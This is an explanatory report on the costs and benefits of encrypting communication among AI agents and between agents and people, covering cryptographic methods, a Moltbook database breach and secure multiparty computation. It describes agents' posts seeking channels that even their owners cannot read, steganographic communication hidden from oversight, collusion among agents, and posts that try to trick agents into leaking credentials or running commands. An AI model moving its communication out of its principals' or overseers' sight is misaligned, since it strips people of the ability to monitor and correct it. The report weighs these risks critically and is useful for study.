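# Does encrypted communication among AI agents, and between agents and people, benefit everyone?

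## What encrypting agent messages does, and the claim to be tested

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and sends messages to carry out a task over several steps, with limited human direction. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose task it is, and runs on a model or platform that a vendor supplies. People use agents to book travel, manage calendars and negotiate transactions, and these agents increasingly deal with other agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) mentions trading agents that negotiate on market platforms and personal assistants that arrange meetings between their owners.

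Anyone who can read these messages learns a lot about the people behind them. Encryption limits who can read them by turning plaintext, a message in readable form, into ciphertext, which only someone with the right key can turn back. This clearly helps the sender when it keeps out a thief, but the benefit to the sender is less clear when it keeps out an auditor, a customer or the agent's own principal.

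### How agents exchange messages

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) sorts agents' communication by whether it is with a user, another agent, or an environment of tools and data. Who can read a message depends more on whose machines it passes through than on which of these is at the other end.

A message between agents inside one vendor's system may not cross a network. Several agents can run in a single program, and then a "message" is text that one part of the program passes to another, where the program's operator can see it. Encrypting it would accomplish little. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026) therefore accept, in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, that some security measures are redundant in some systems, and they write mainly about agents that communicate over local or public networks.

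Agents from different organisations need a shared format to communicate. One widely supported standard is Agent2Agent (A2A). Google launched it in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open software projects. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the first stable version came out in March 2026. In April, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported in August that the protocol was moving to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also oversees the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

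An exchange over A2A begins with an "agent card", a file at a fixed web address in which an organisation lists what its agent can do and where to send work. A second agent fetches the card, sends a message to the address on it, and typically gets back a numbered task that it can track until the work is finished. The two agents exchange messages and results but do not share memory or tools.

In a human-agent team, one or more people share a task and a conversation with one or more agents. A person's message to an agent starts on a phone or laptop, passes through the servers of a messaging app or the vendor, and ends wherever the agent runs.

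In each of these networked settings, messages may pass through an intermediary. In the loan application example in *AgentCrypt* (2025), Agent 1 asks Agent 5 for the applicant's credit score, and the request and the answer travel through Agents 2, 3 and 4. Without encryption, all three see the score, though none of them needs it. *TrustedARI* (2026) describes routing services that also assemble an agent's request for it. When such a service places an order in an online shop, it sees the buyer's identity, the delivery address and the product.

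### Keys, endpoints and metadata

A key is a secret value, in practice a long random number. Two agents that share a key can use it to encrypt messages to each other and decrypt them. Agents that have never dealt with each other must first agree on a key over a line that others may be watching, and the classic method is the Diffie–Hellman exchange. Both sides start from public numbers $g$ and $p$. Agent A picks a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a \bmod p$. Agent B picks a secret number $b$ and sends $g^b \bmod p$. Each raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, modulo $p$, and both get $g^{ab} \bmod p$, from which they derive the key. An eavesdropper sees the two numbers sent but has no practical way to compute $g^{ab} \bmod p$ from them, provided the numbers are well chosen and large enough. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would make that computation practical,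 and Budzyn and colleagues warn of attackers who store ciphertext now to decrypt it once such a computer exists.

Encryption in transit protects a message as it crosses the network, but the servers that relay the message can read it. The usual form on the web is TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, and it protects the connection between two machines. A2A's enterprise guidance requires TLS for all production traffic. It also recommends detailed logs, audit trails, and a management gateway in front of agents that outsiders can reach. A gateway that checks requests against company policy normally ends one TLS connection and opens another, and it handles the message in plaintext in between. Companies install such gateways to inspect and control what passes through them.

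With end-to-end encryption, only the endpoints, meaning the devices or processes that encrypt or decrypt a message, can undo the encryption. *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, 2023), an expired draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, requires four properties. Confidentiality means that only the sender and the intended recipients can read the plaintext, so decryption at any point along the way breaks it. Integrity means that the recipient can detect any alteration. Authentication means that each side can check who the other is. Forward secrecy means that an attacker who breaks into an endpoint today cannot decrypt messages captured last month, because the endpoints keep deriving new keys and destroying old ones. For the same reason, a company that stored only the ciphertext of its agent's messages cannot decrypt it later, even for honest record-keeping.

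*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using TLS for all agent communication and adding end-to-end encryption for sensitive content, so that proxies and load balancers cannot read it.

Even then, a message's metadata (sender, recipient, time and size) stays visible. The Pilot Protocol, a network for AI agents, uses end-to-end encryption on its secure channel, so its relays cannot read what the agents send, but they can see the source, destination, port, packet size and timing. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) uses metadata to analyse the social structure of 626 agents on that network. If one person's agent writes to four airlines within ten minutes, a relay's operator can guess that a trip is coming without reading the messages. Knodel says metadata is often as sensitive as content and is hard to remove entirely, since servers need some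 of it to deliver anything.

### Signatures protect a message without hiding it

Two of the main attacks on agents' messages do not depend on reading them. One is impersonation, in which an attacker passes off its own agent as someone else's, and the other is tampering, in which an intermediary changes a message in transit. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack called shadowing that combines the two. The attacker copies a trusted agent card and changes only the web address, so that other agents send their work to the attacker.

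The defence is a digital signature. The sender holds a private key $sk$ and publishes a matching public key $pk$. For a message $m$, the sender computes $s = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m)$ and sends both $m$ and $s$. Anyone with $pk$ can run $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, s)$, which succeeds only if the holder of $sk$ signed exactly this message. The message can be sent in plaintext. If an agent signs "My client can spend up to €900" and a relay changes the figure to €1,900, verification fails, even though the relay could read the whole message.

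Encryption without authentication doesn't protect messages from an attacker who can intercept and replace them. In the key exchange above, an attacker between A and B can run a separate exchange with each, decrypt every message that arrives, and encrypt it again for the other agent. Budzyn and colleagues therefore want both agents to prove their identity with certificates when they open a connection, which is called mutual TLS. Ordinary TLS authenticates only the server, and the client usually shows an access token that somebody could steal and reuse.

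Mutual TLS protects each connection separately, but a message may cross several. An agent in the middle of a chain can receive a message over one authenticated connection, alter it, and pass it on over the next. So the same paper adds a signed envelope around the message itself, which stays with it across every hop. However, software that reads a JSON message and writes it out again may change its spacing or order, so even an honest relay can break the signature. A2A's rules for signed cards deal with this by putting the text into one standard form before signing.

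A signature ties a message to a key, but Ghumare notes that the recipient must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Similarly, a TLS certificate ties a key to a domain name, but according to *InterSAGE* (2026) it does not show who built the agent, what code it runs or who authorised it. A valid signature also does not protect anyone from an agent that an attacker has already taken over.

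Signatures are often a better alternative to encryption. A company that mainly fears impostors and altered orders can sign every message and still let its auditors read them all. A case for encryption therefore has to rest on someone's need to keep the content from someone else.

As a side effect, signatures let the recipient prove to outsiders what the sender wrote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* counts this as a benefit, which it is in a dispute over a broken promise. But designers of private messaging often want deniability, meaning that the recipient cannot prove to others who wrote a message. Knodel lists deniability among the desirable features of an encrypted system.

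### One message under five arrangements

Suppose a client has an AI agent book a flight to Lisbon. The agent tells an airline's agent that the client can spend up to €900. The message passes through the platform of the vendor that supplies the client's agent, then through a relay that a third company operates. The table shows who can read the budget. In the third row, the vendor runs both agents. In the last two rows, each agent and its model run on a machine that the agent's own principal controls.

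| Arrangement | Someone tapping the network | The relay | The vendor | The client or the airline, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone kept a log and shares it |
| Encrypted in transit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone kept a log and shares it |
| Encrypted under the vendor's key | No | No | Yes | Only if the vendor decrypts it for them |
| End-to-end encrypted under the principals' keys | No | No | No | Only if their own agent kept a readable copy |
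| End-to-end encrypted, with an audit copy for each principal | No | No | No | Yes, each from its own copy |

The table has no column for the airline's agent because that agent, as the recipient, reads the budget in every row. Encryption cannot protect a client whose own agent tells the seller the most the client will pay. A client who worries about that needs an agent that keeps the figure private. Encryption can stop the relay from passing the figure to the airline's competitors or to anyone else who would pay for it.

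The client's ability to read the messages does not improve steadily down the table. When a message is encrypted under the vendor's key, the relay cannot read it, but the client depends on the vendor to find out what the client's own agent wrote. End-to-end encryption under the principals' keys removes that dependence but can leave no one with a lasting record. This also affects outsiders such as courts and regulators, which cannot read the message directly in any of the five arrangements and have to ask whoever holds a readable version. Several parties hold one in the first two rows, but possibly no one does in the fourth.

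An audit copy is a readable record kept for later inspection, separate from the encrypted copy that the recipient gets. The client's agent can produce one by encrypting the message once under a fresh key, then encrypting that short key separately for the airline's agent, the client's archive and the airline's archive. All three can then open the message, but the relay cannot. If the sender also signs the message, each archive can be used to check the other, because an agent that leaves an awkward message out of its own principal's archive cannot remove the signed copy from the other side's.

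Whether this still counts as end-to-end encryption depends on what an "end" is. Knodel says it can be a user, a device or a set of devices that the user controls. An archive held by the client easily fits that description. Key escrow does not, because a third party holds a spare key, and Knodel groups it with back doors.

### Keys that "only the agent" holds

A vendor or designer may say that only the agents can read their messages. In *MAGIQ* (2026), a proposed system for governing agents, the user generates an agent's keys and the agent then stores the private ones locally. This means the private keys are on a machine that has an operator.

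An agent is a running program, so its key sits in memory or on a disk, as does each message just before encryption and just after decryption. Someone with full control of the machine can copy the key, read the plaintext, or change the program so that it writes a second copy of each message somewhere else, all without breaking any cryptography. Budzyn and colleagues describe a monitoring tool, AgentSight, that uses this kind of access to help security teams. It works inside the operating system's kernel, intercepts encrypted traffic between an agent and an outside language model, and recovers the meaning of the messages, so that a security team can connect the model's answer with what the agent did next.

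A second opening exists wherever a vendor hosts the model, because a language model has to process the text of a message to act on it. An agent on the client's laptop may decrypt the airline's reply privately and then send the decrypted text to the vendor's servers to work out an answer. The last two rows of the table hold only if this does not happen. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that are meant to shut out even the machine's operator, can narrow both openings, and *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) surveys their use for agents. Other methods allow computing on data while it stays encrypted.

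Outside such special set-ups, whoever operates an agent's hardware can get at a key that "only the agent" holds. If the client runs the hardware, the client can read the messages. If the vendor runs it, the vendor can read them, and the client and everyone else without access to the machine are the most likely to be shut out.

### The proposition

Engineers have good reasons to want encryption. Budzyn and colleagues call authenticated encryption mandatory for agent-to-agent protocols because even simple messages can carry valuable business information. *AgentCrypt* calls encryption necessary wherever sensitive data travels through a chain of agents. Both claims concern what the communicating parties need for their security. This report tests the much stronger claim that encrypted communication among AI agents, and between agents and people, benefits everyone.

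"Universally beneficial" means that every affected party, outsiders included, ends up at least as well off as under the best available alternative. Write $u_i(x)$ for how well off party $i$ is under arrangement $x$, $E$ for the encrypted arrangement and $A$ for the alternative. The proposition then requires

$$u_i(E) \ge u_i(A) \quad \text{for every affected party } i.$$

This is stricter than asking whether the gains exceed the losses. Suppose encryption saves a million travellers €10 each but deprives one defrauded customer of the record that would have won a refund. The total gains far exceed the loss, but the inequality fails because that customer is worse off.

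The comparison depends heavily on $A$. Almost anything looks good compared with plaintext, but plaintext is rarely the best option available. TLS with signed messages is available, and in many cases so is end-to-end encryption with audit copies. The parties may rank these options differently. A fair choice of $A$ is the arrangement that meets the same need for security with the least burden on anyone else.

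The test also depends on who counts as "everyone." The counterexamples worth looking for are those in which the losers had some claim to what they lost. A principal, for example, has a claim to know what its own agent promised, and a buyer has a claim to sellers who compete. A thief who used to read the traffic is also worse off under encryption, but that loss refutes the proposition only on a completely literal reading and should not count against it.

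The proposition covers every case, so a single counterexample of this sort refutes it. But a refutation alone would do little to help someone decide whether to encrypt a particular channel. Knowing the conditions under which the inequality holds would help more. Four questions, applicable to any case, help identify those conditions.

The table shows that two systems with the same ciphers give opposite results for the client, depending on whether the vendor or the client holds the key. Saying who holds a key means naming a person or an organisation, as the case of the agent's "own" key shows.

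To judge what is lost when agents' messages are encrypted, we need to compare who could read them before and after, and how useful that reading was. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), hosted by the Australian government's industry department, warns that oversight suffers when agents' reasoning and communication become illegible. It adds that monitoring can itself push agents towards secret codes if the overseer's constraints conflict with the agents' objectives. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues go further and argue that coordination between agents can be impossible to tell from innocent exchange, even for an observer who sees every message. Since overseers can miss coordination even in plaintext, encryption may reduce oversight less than it first appears. Even so, an overseer who might miss a hidden code in a readable log is better placed than one with no log.

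Information is worth money in a negotiation, so hiding it from one party usually gives another more bargaining power. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which summarizes a 2025 study of risks from many interacting agents, lists private information among the causes of deception and conflict, and collusion among the main ways such systems fail. Collusion is cooperation among some parties that harms others who are entitled to competition or oversight. Encryption between a client's agent and an airline's agent keeps outsiders from learning the client's budget, but encryption between two airlines' agents could help the airlines agree on fares.

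The foundation's summary also names competition as a pressure that can favour undesirable behaviour. If one firm encrypts its agents' traffic and drops its audit copies, it may save money and reduce its exposure to lawsuits, while competitors that stay open still bear the expense and the legal risk. The pressure on them to give up caution or openness, because a rival who does so would gain ground, is called race dynamics. $E$ therefore has to represent the situation after competitors have responded, since an encrypted channel that harms nobody while one firm uses it may fail the test once every firm has one.

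## Moltbook: agents' private messages stored without protection

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people can watch. Matt Schlicht, a technology entrepreneur, launched it in late January 2026. Many of the agents use OpenClaw, open-source software that runs an agent on its owner's computer, with access to the owner's files and messaging apps. Owners create an agent, usually give it a few personality traits, and direct it to join (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). The agents could also send each other private messages.

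### What Wiz found in the database

Schlicht said that AI had written all of the site's code. Within days of the launch, researchers at the cloud security firm Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that publishing this kind of key is normal, provided the operator also sets rules for which records each user may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone who copied the key could access the whole production database, about 4.75 million records.

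The database held 1.5 million access tokens, each enough to take over an agent's account, and about 35,000 email addresses, 29,631 of them from people who had signed up for early access to a planned product. It also held 4,060 private conversations between agents, which Moltbook stored "without any encryption or access controls". Some of these conversations contained OpenAI API keys in plaintext. Anyone who has such a key can use OpenAI's models at the owner's expense.

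Outsiders could also write to the database. Moltbook's first repairs blocked access to the private messages but left public posts open to editing. Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, then tested this by changing the title and text of an existing post. The repairs took several rounds, and Moltbook closed the last exposed tables a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact on 31 January. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the breach forced the site offline for about 44 hours and that Moltbook reset every agent's token.

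The records also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. That figure is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had, because Moltbook did not limit registrations. Nagli told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts.

### Which protection would have stopped which harm

The table compares three protections. The first is access rules, which Moltbook lacked. The second is end-to-end encryption of private messages, with the keys stored on the owners' computers. The third is a digital signature on every post and every request to the server, checked against a public key that the reader can trust.

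| Harm | Access rules | End-to-end encryption | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders read private messages and the API keys in them | Prevent it | Prevents it | No help |
| Moltbook's operator reads private messages | No help | Prevents it | No help |
| Outsiders steal a token and pose as an agent | Prevent it | No help | Prevent it |
| Outsiders rewrite an existing post | Prevent it | No help | Let readers detect it |
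| Outsiders collect email addresses | Prevent it | No help | No help |
| A person poses as an AI agent from an account of their own | No help | No help | No help |
| An agent reveals its owner's data in a public post | No help | No help | No help |
| A public post tricks agents into harmful actions | No help | No help | No help |

Signatures help against token theft by removing the need for tokens. Moltbook would store only each agent's public key, which is useless to a thief.

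Access rules alone would have prevented everything Wiz was able to do with the database. But they work only while the operator gets every setting right, and Wiz traced this breach to a single setting. With end-to-end encryption, the same mistake would have exposed 4,060 unreadable conversations. The owners had no way to check Moltbook's settings, and with encryption the privacy of their messages would not have depended on those settings.

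Encryption would also have had few drawbacks here. Moltbook didn't need to read a private message to deliver it. Because OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer, the owner could have kept the decryption key and a readable copy of everything the agent sent or received. Moltbook's operator would have had fewer secrets to lose. Even OpenAI, which had no part in the site, would have had fewer of its customers' API keys exposed.

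The person most likely to be worse off is an owner who wants the platform to scan private messages for scams, which encryption would prevent. However, the owner's own software can scan messages after decrypting them. If owners have such software, encryption comes very close to benefiting everyone in this case, even compared with properly configured access rules, which Moltbook lacked.

To encrypt messages securely on Moltbook, agents would have needed a way to check each other's public keys that didn't depend on the platform. Agents normally look up keys in a directory, and the platform is the obvious place to keep one. An attacker who could write to Moltbook's database could have replaced an agent's public key with the attacker's own, and other agents would then have encrypted new messages to the attacker. Encryption also would not have hidden metadata, or any text that an agent sent to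 a model on a vendor's servers.

The harms in the last three rows of the table may matter as much as the breach. *Form Without Function* (2026), which searched Moltbook's text for sensitive data, warns that the site's public feed mixes owners' personal data with agents' credentials. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts and labelled 18.28% of them toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were labelled "manipulative", a category that by the paper's own account may be too broad. The malicious category is more reliable because a security expert reviewed its posts. It contains 3,378 posts, or 1.48% of all those classified, including attempts to get agents to hand over credentials, install untrusted add-ons or run commands on their owners' machines. A signature on such a post would confirm which account sent it, but an agent might still obey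 it.

### The posts asking for private channels

Before Wiz published its findings, Moltbook was famous for posts in which agents seemed to want more privacy. The Blaze's *AI chatbots are creating private spaces where 'our humans' can't see* quotes a thread in which an agent objected to holding every meaningful conversation in public and proposed encrypted messaging between agents that nobody could read, "not the server, not even the humans", unless the agents chose to share. Another agent, Pablo, posted about communication "that humans cant read", which would let agents coordinate without being understood by observers who didn't need to be involved.

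Other agents objected. One called Lemonade said that a human with the same tools could decode anything an agent could. This is a good objection to a secret language or a homemade code, but it's weaker against proper encryption, because a human with the same software still lacks the key. However, an OpenClaw agent's key would normally be on its owner's computer, so the objection still holds for the owner, who is the person most likely to care. Another agent, Pumpkin, questioned whether agents needed to hide at all: "The conversations we have here are not secrets. They are the work."

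The channels that agents claimed to have built had little substance. Gizmodo reported in *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now* that the address of a supposed encrypted platform led to what looked like nothing. An agent called AgentComms announced a relay for direct messages between agents, but according to The Blaze, a human YouTuber managed to sign up for it.

### Who wrote the posts, and what they show

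Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced AI, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. In a statement quoted by 9to5Mac, he said that two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that doesn't exist. The thread in The Blaze also reads like an advertisement, with a list of reasons to want a private channel followed by an invitation to "check it out".

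Posing as an agent was easy. Wiz found that a person could post through an agent's account with one simple command, and Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* mentions a Wired reporter who passed as a bot with help from ChatGPT. Even when an agent wrote a post, its owner may have chosen the topic. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of the site's content, states that it cannot distinguish autonomous agents from ones that people direct or operate.

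Li tried to separate them by timing. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every few hours, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals, and a human who steps in should disturb the pattern. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean:

$$\mathrm{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced (54.8%). The rest were unclear. None of the six viral topics in the study began with a clearly autonomous account.

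The result for secret languages, the topic closest to private channels, was inconclusive. Li could not classify the account that started the topic and rated its origin as mixed. Talk of secret languages fell from 0.75% of content before the shutdown to 0.48% after it, the smallest drop among the six topics.

The method can also misclassify accounts, because a person can schedule a script to post human-written text every four hours, and an autonomous agent can post irregularly when its computer is switched off. Li's main check on the method is the shutdown, but Li explains it in two incompatible ways. Li writes in one passage that human-operated accounts return first because autonomous agents have to wait for their owners to log them in again, and in another that autonomous agents return first because they need no such help. So the percentages are best read as rough estimates from a preprint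 that has not been peer reviewed.

There is also evidence that agents can write this kind of post without much human help. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that the blogger Scott Alexander connected his own agent to the site, and its posts read much like the others. Some agents probably asked for privacy without their owners telling them to.

Even an authentic request would be weak evidence of what an agent wants. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) points out that language models learn from science fiction about scheming machines and from forums where people often ask to continue a chat in private. A model placed on a forum for bots may ask for a private channel because bots in that setting are likely to write such requests. Once one agent posts the idea, others read it and write similar posts. 10a Labs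 describes files in which people set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits, so a request for secrecy may simply fit the character the owner wrote.

Kahn contrasts this with a 2017 experiment at Facebook, in which researchers trained bots to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The bots drifted into a shorthand that looked like gibberish to people, because training rewarded good deals but not proper English. The shorthand helped the bots get what their training rewarded, while the Moltbook posts contain no comparable sign that secrecy helped an agent achieve anything. Dhruv Batra, one of the Facebook researchers, told Kahn that future agents with much more of this trial-and-error training might well develop communication that people struggle to monitor.

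A better test of whether agents seek secrecy would give many agents known instructions and a choice between an open channel and a closed one that is harder to use. If agents kept choosing the closed channel when nothing in their instructions favoured secrecy, this would suggest a real tendency to seek it. The Moltbook posts show that agents can spread the idea of a hidden channel and that people are ready to sell them one. An agent with the right tools could sign up for such a channel, and the risk to its owner would be the same whether or not the agent wants anything.

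### Hiding from the platform and hiding from one's principal

The thread's phrase "not the server, not even the humans" combines a request to hide messages from the server with a request to hide them from people. The breach strongly supports the first, because Moltbook could deliver messages without reading them, and its ability to read them put the agents' owners in danger. But the breach gives no reason to hide messages from the owners, who are the agents' principals. They were among its victims, and many of the secrets in the database were theirs.

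Suppose an agent sends its owner's OpenAI key to another agent in a private message, as agents on Moltbook did. If the owner can read the message but the platform can't, a thief who copies the database learns nothing, and the owner can notice the mistake and cancel the key. Hiding the message from the owner as well adds no protection against outsiders. It also removes the owner's chance to correct the agent, and the owner may learn of the mistake only when a large bill arrives. Compared with the first arrangement, this one fails the test, because the owner is worse off and has a strong claim to know what the agent did with the key.

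An agent would struggle to keep its owner from reading such a channel on a computer the owner controls, but the owner has to think to look. An owner who runs dozens of agents and keeps no logs may know as little about their messages as one locked out by encryption. Access is useful only if it includes a record that the owner or the owner's software checks.

### Moltbook since the breach

Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook. *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr were to join Meta's AI division. In Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026), a Meta spokesperson praised the founders' "always-on directory" for connecting agents.

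The site was still running in October. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) analysed 24,538 public posts and found that ten accounts wrote 52% of its sample from June to September, while the top ten wrote 6% in the viral phase. The share of posts with terms about consciousness and existence fell from 5.4% to 1.1%, and the share about security and permissions rose from 6.8% to 13.8%. Exame does not attribute these changes to the sale.

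An owner can now claim an agent by confirming an email address and posting a code on X. Moltbook lists 2.92 million registered agents, but only 214,000 (7.3%) as verified and linked to a person. The link makes it easier to hold someone responsible for what an agent posts, though it does not show who chose the words. The repairs that Wiz describes restricted outsiders' access to the database but did not encrypt the private messages. Unless Moltbook has added encryption since, Meta, which now runs the site, can still read the messages.

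## Agents of rival organisations computing on data that neither reveals

Encryption could have protected two agents' messages on Moltbook from everyone else, but it would not have protected the agents' owners from each other. A hospital that sends encrypted patient records to a rival still reveals them to that rival. Rival organisations often share nothing, even when both would benefit from an answer that depends on both sets of data. For example, two hospitals might want to know whether a drug causes a side effect too rare for either to detect alone.

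Some cryptographic methods let the hospitals' agents compute that answer while hiding each side's records from the other. This is the strongest positive argument for encrypted communication among agents, because encryption can make possible an exchange that would not otherwise happen. The argument is weaker if both sides already trust an intermediary, such as an accountant or a research institute, who could read both data sets in plaintext and report the answer.

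### Cooperation between parties that distrust each other

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports early-stage science and technology, brought sixty researchers, engineers and funders to San Francisco in July 2023 to discuss cryptography, security and AI. In *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, Duettmann, Peterson and Miller (2023) describe the two questions that motivated the meeting: how these technologies can secure cooperation among humans, and how to extend them to cooperation between humans and emerging AIs.

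One of the talks was titled "Decentralized Voluntary Cooperation". When cooperation is voluntary, a firm will join an exchange only if it expects to gain. The more it would have to reveal, the more it risks, and the more exchanges it will refuse. If cryptography lets the firm and its counterpart reveal only a single answer, both can accept exchanges they used to turn down.

This argument covers only the parties who are asked for their consent. It also assumes they understand what the answer will reveal, which is easy to get wrong, as the price example below shows. Duettmann and colleagues call the field nascent but possibly of fundamental importance. Their report records a workshop and doesn't measure any benefits. The workshop also treated collusion among AIs as a problem to solve, and one of the winning proposals was a project on preventing it.

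The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, is building a programme on a similar idea. In *Scaling Trust* (2026), ARIA expects AI agents to greatly reduce transaction costs, meaning what people spend on finding someone to deal with, negotiating terms and enforcing the agreement. It plans to fund open-source tools and basic research, and to run an "Arena" in which teams test their systems against each other for multi-million-pound prizes.

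Some of ARIA's examples concern the cost of sharing data privately. Two organisations that want to do this now need custom legal agreements and specialist cryptographers, which a large drug company can afford but a small clinic can't. ARIA thinks agents could set up such an exchange in seconds. Other examples describe agreements that hardly exist today, such as a borrower showing a lender a financial history and getting proof that the lender deleted it after the loan decision.

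An agent might be erased after reading a competitor's accounts, whereas a human negotiator can't forget them. Suppose a buyer's agent examines a takeover target's accounts on sealed hardware, reports only whether the asking price is fair, and is then erased. If the target can verify the erasure, it can show the agent much more than it would show the buyer's staff. But the proof has to cover every copy of the data, including any the agent hid in its report.

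ARIA calls these abilities the "AI Advantage". The same list includes steganographic communication, in which agents conceal the true nature of their exchanges from oversight. The programme is meant to build trust, but an overseer would have good reason to fear this ability. The programme's design does require an agent to report the outcome to its user in a form that the user can inspect and verify. ARIA presents its applications as speculation and offers no measurements of their benefits.

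### Calculating with ciphertext

Homomorphic encryption lets one party calculate with another party's data without decrypting it. Suppose a clinic wants a rival's agent to run a statistical model on a patient's results $m$. The process has four steps:

1. The clinic's agent generates a public key $pk$ for encrypting, a secret key $sk$ for decrypting, and an evaluation key $evk$ for calculating.
2. It encrypts the results as $c = \mathrm{Encrypt}(pk, m)$ and sends $c$ and $evk$ to the rival's agent.
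3. The rival's agent applies its model $f$ to the ciphertext by running $\mathrm{Eval}(evk, c, f)$. This produces a new ciphertext, which it sends back.
4. The clinic's agent decrypts the new ciphertext and gets the model's answer:

$$\mathrm{Decrypt}(sk, \mathrm{Eval}(evk, c, f)) = f(m).$$

The rival sees neither the patient's results nor the answer. A scheme is *fully* homomorphic if it can handle any function $f$, at least in principle.

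This works well when only one side supplies secret data. If both sides encrypt their data under the clinic's key, the clinic can decrypt the rival's data. They can prevent this by generating a key in two parts, so that decryption requires both parts.

In secure multiparty computation, several parties each hold a secret. In one common form, each party splits its secret into random-looking shares and gives one to every participant. Suppose three firms have fraud losses of 120, 300 and 80, and want to know the total without revealing their own figures. Each firm picks two random numbers below 1,000, then chooses a third so that the three add up to its loss, ignoring any thousands in the sum. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other firms.

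| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Secret loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A splits its loss | 417 | 836 | 867 | 120 |
| Firm B splits its loss | 255 | 610 | 435 | 300 |
| Firm C splits its loss | 702 | 149 | 229 | 80 |
| Total, dropping thousands | 374 | 595 | 531 | 500 |

Each firm adds up the shares in its own column and announces the result. The three results add up to 1,500, and dropping the thousand gives 500, the correct total. Firm A has seen only one share of B's loss and one of C's, and each looks like a random number. The firms still need encrypted connections, since an eavesdropper who collected all three of B's shares could add them up to find B's loss.

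But if A and C share their figures, they can subtract them from the total of 500 and learn that B lost 300. No cryptography can prevent this, because they need only the total and their own figures. With just two firms, each would learn the other's loss as soon as it saw the total.

Adding secrets is easy with shares, but multiplying or comparing them takes further rounds of messages. Two parties can also use a garbled circuit, in which one party breaks the calculation into small steps and encrypts a table of possible results for each. The other party receives just enough keys to open one entry per table, and follows these entries to the answer without learning the first party's inputs.

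ARIA concedes that this kind of cryptography isn't yet practical for many applications. Secure hardware, such as the enclaves described earlier, can do similar jobs today with weaker guarantees. The agency suggests using hardware when little is at stake, and cryptography for high-stakes calculations that either need little computing power or are worth waiting for.

### AgentCrypt's three levels

A team at the American bank J.P. Morgan has built and tested a system for controlling what agents reveal. The team's paper, *AgentCrypt*, first appeared in December 2025, and later versions, up to May 2026, revised the system's levels and security definitions. Because language models make unpredictable mistakes, an agent may protect medical records only most of the time, which isn't good enough for a hospital. The team therefore put the protection in a conventional program, the "wrapper", which follows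 fixed rules regardless of what the model does.

At Level 1, agents exchange plaintext with no restrictions. The paper recommends this only for information that isn't sensitive, such as general product details from a customer-service chatbot.

Level 2 covers database lookups. Each cell in a database has a tag naming a policy, a rule about who may read it. When the database's agent fetches a cell, its tool encrypts the content under that policy before the agent receives it. In the paper's example, an HR agent asks for the salary of an employee called Aron on behalf of his manager, Alice, but confuses him with Aaron. Alice receives Aaron's salary as a ciphertext that only Aaron's manager can decrypt, so it stays private, though she doesn't get the answer she needed.

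The method is identity-based encryption, in which any text, such as an email address or the name of a policy, can serve as a public key. A key centre holds a master secret and uses it to issue a private key to each person who satisfies the policy. Senders therefore don't need to look up a key for every recipient.

Level 3 adds calculation. The agent may combine several private items, and the wrapper encrypts the result so that only people with access to every one of them can read it. If $P_i$ is the set of people allowed to read item $i$, the readers of the result are

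$$P_{\text{result}} = P_1 \cap P_2 \cap \dots \cap P_k.$$

The rule is this strict because an answer can leak facts it doesn't state. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She is allowed to see either salary, but which one she gets would tell her whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. Under the rule, Alice can't decrypt the result because Charlie's salary contributed to it.

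Without exceptions, the rule would also prevent a company from seeing how it compares with its sector's average, because that average depends on competitors' private figures. *AgentCrypt* therefore allows approved tools that compute a fixed function and attach a looser policy to the result. Someone has to judge which functions are safe. An average over forty companies may reveal little about any of them, but if there are only two, each can work out the other's figure from the average.

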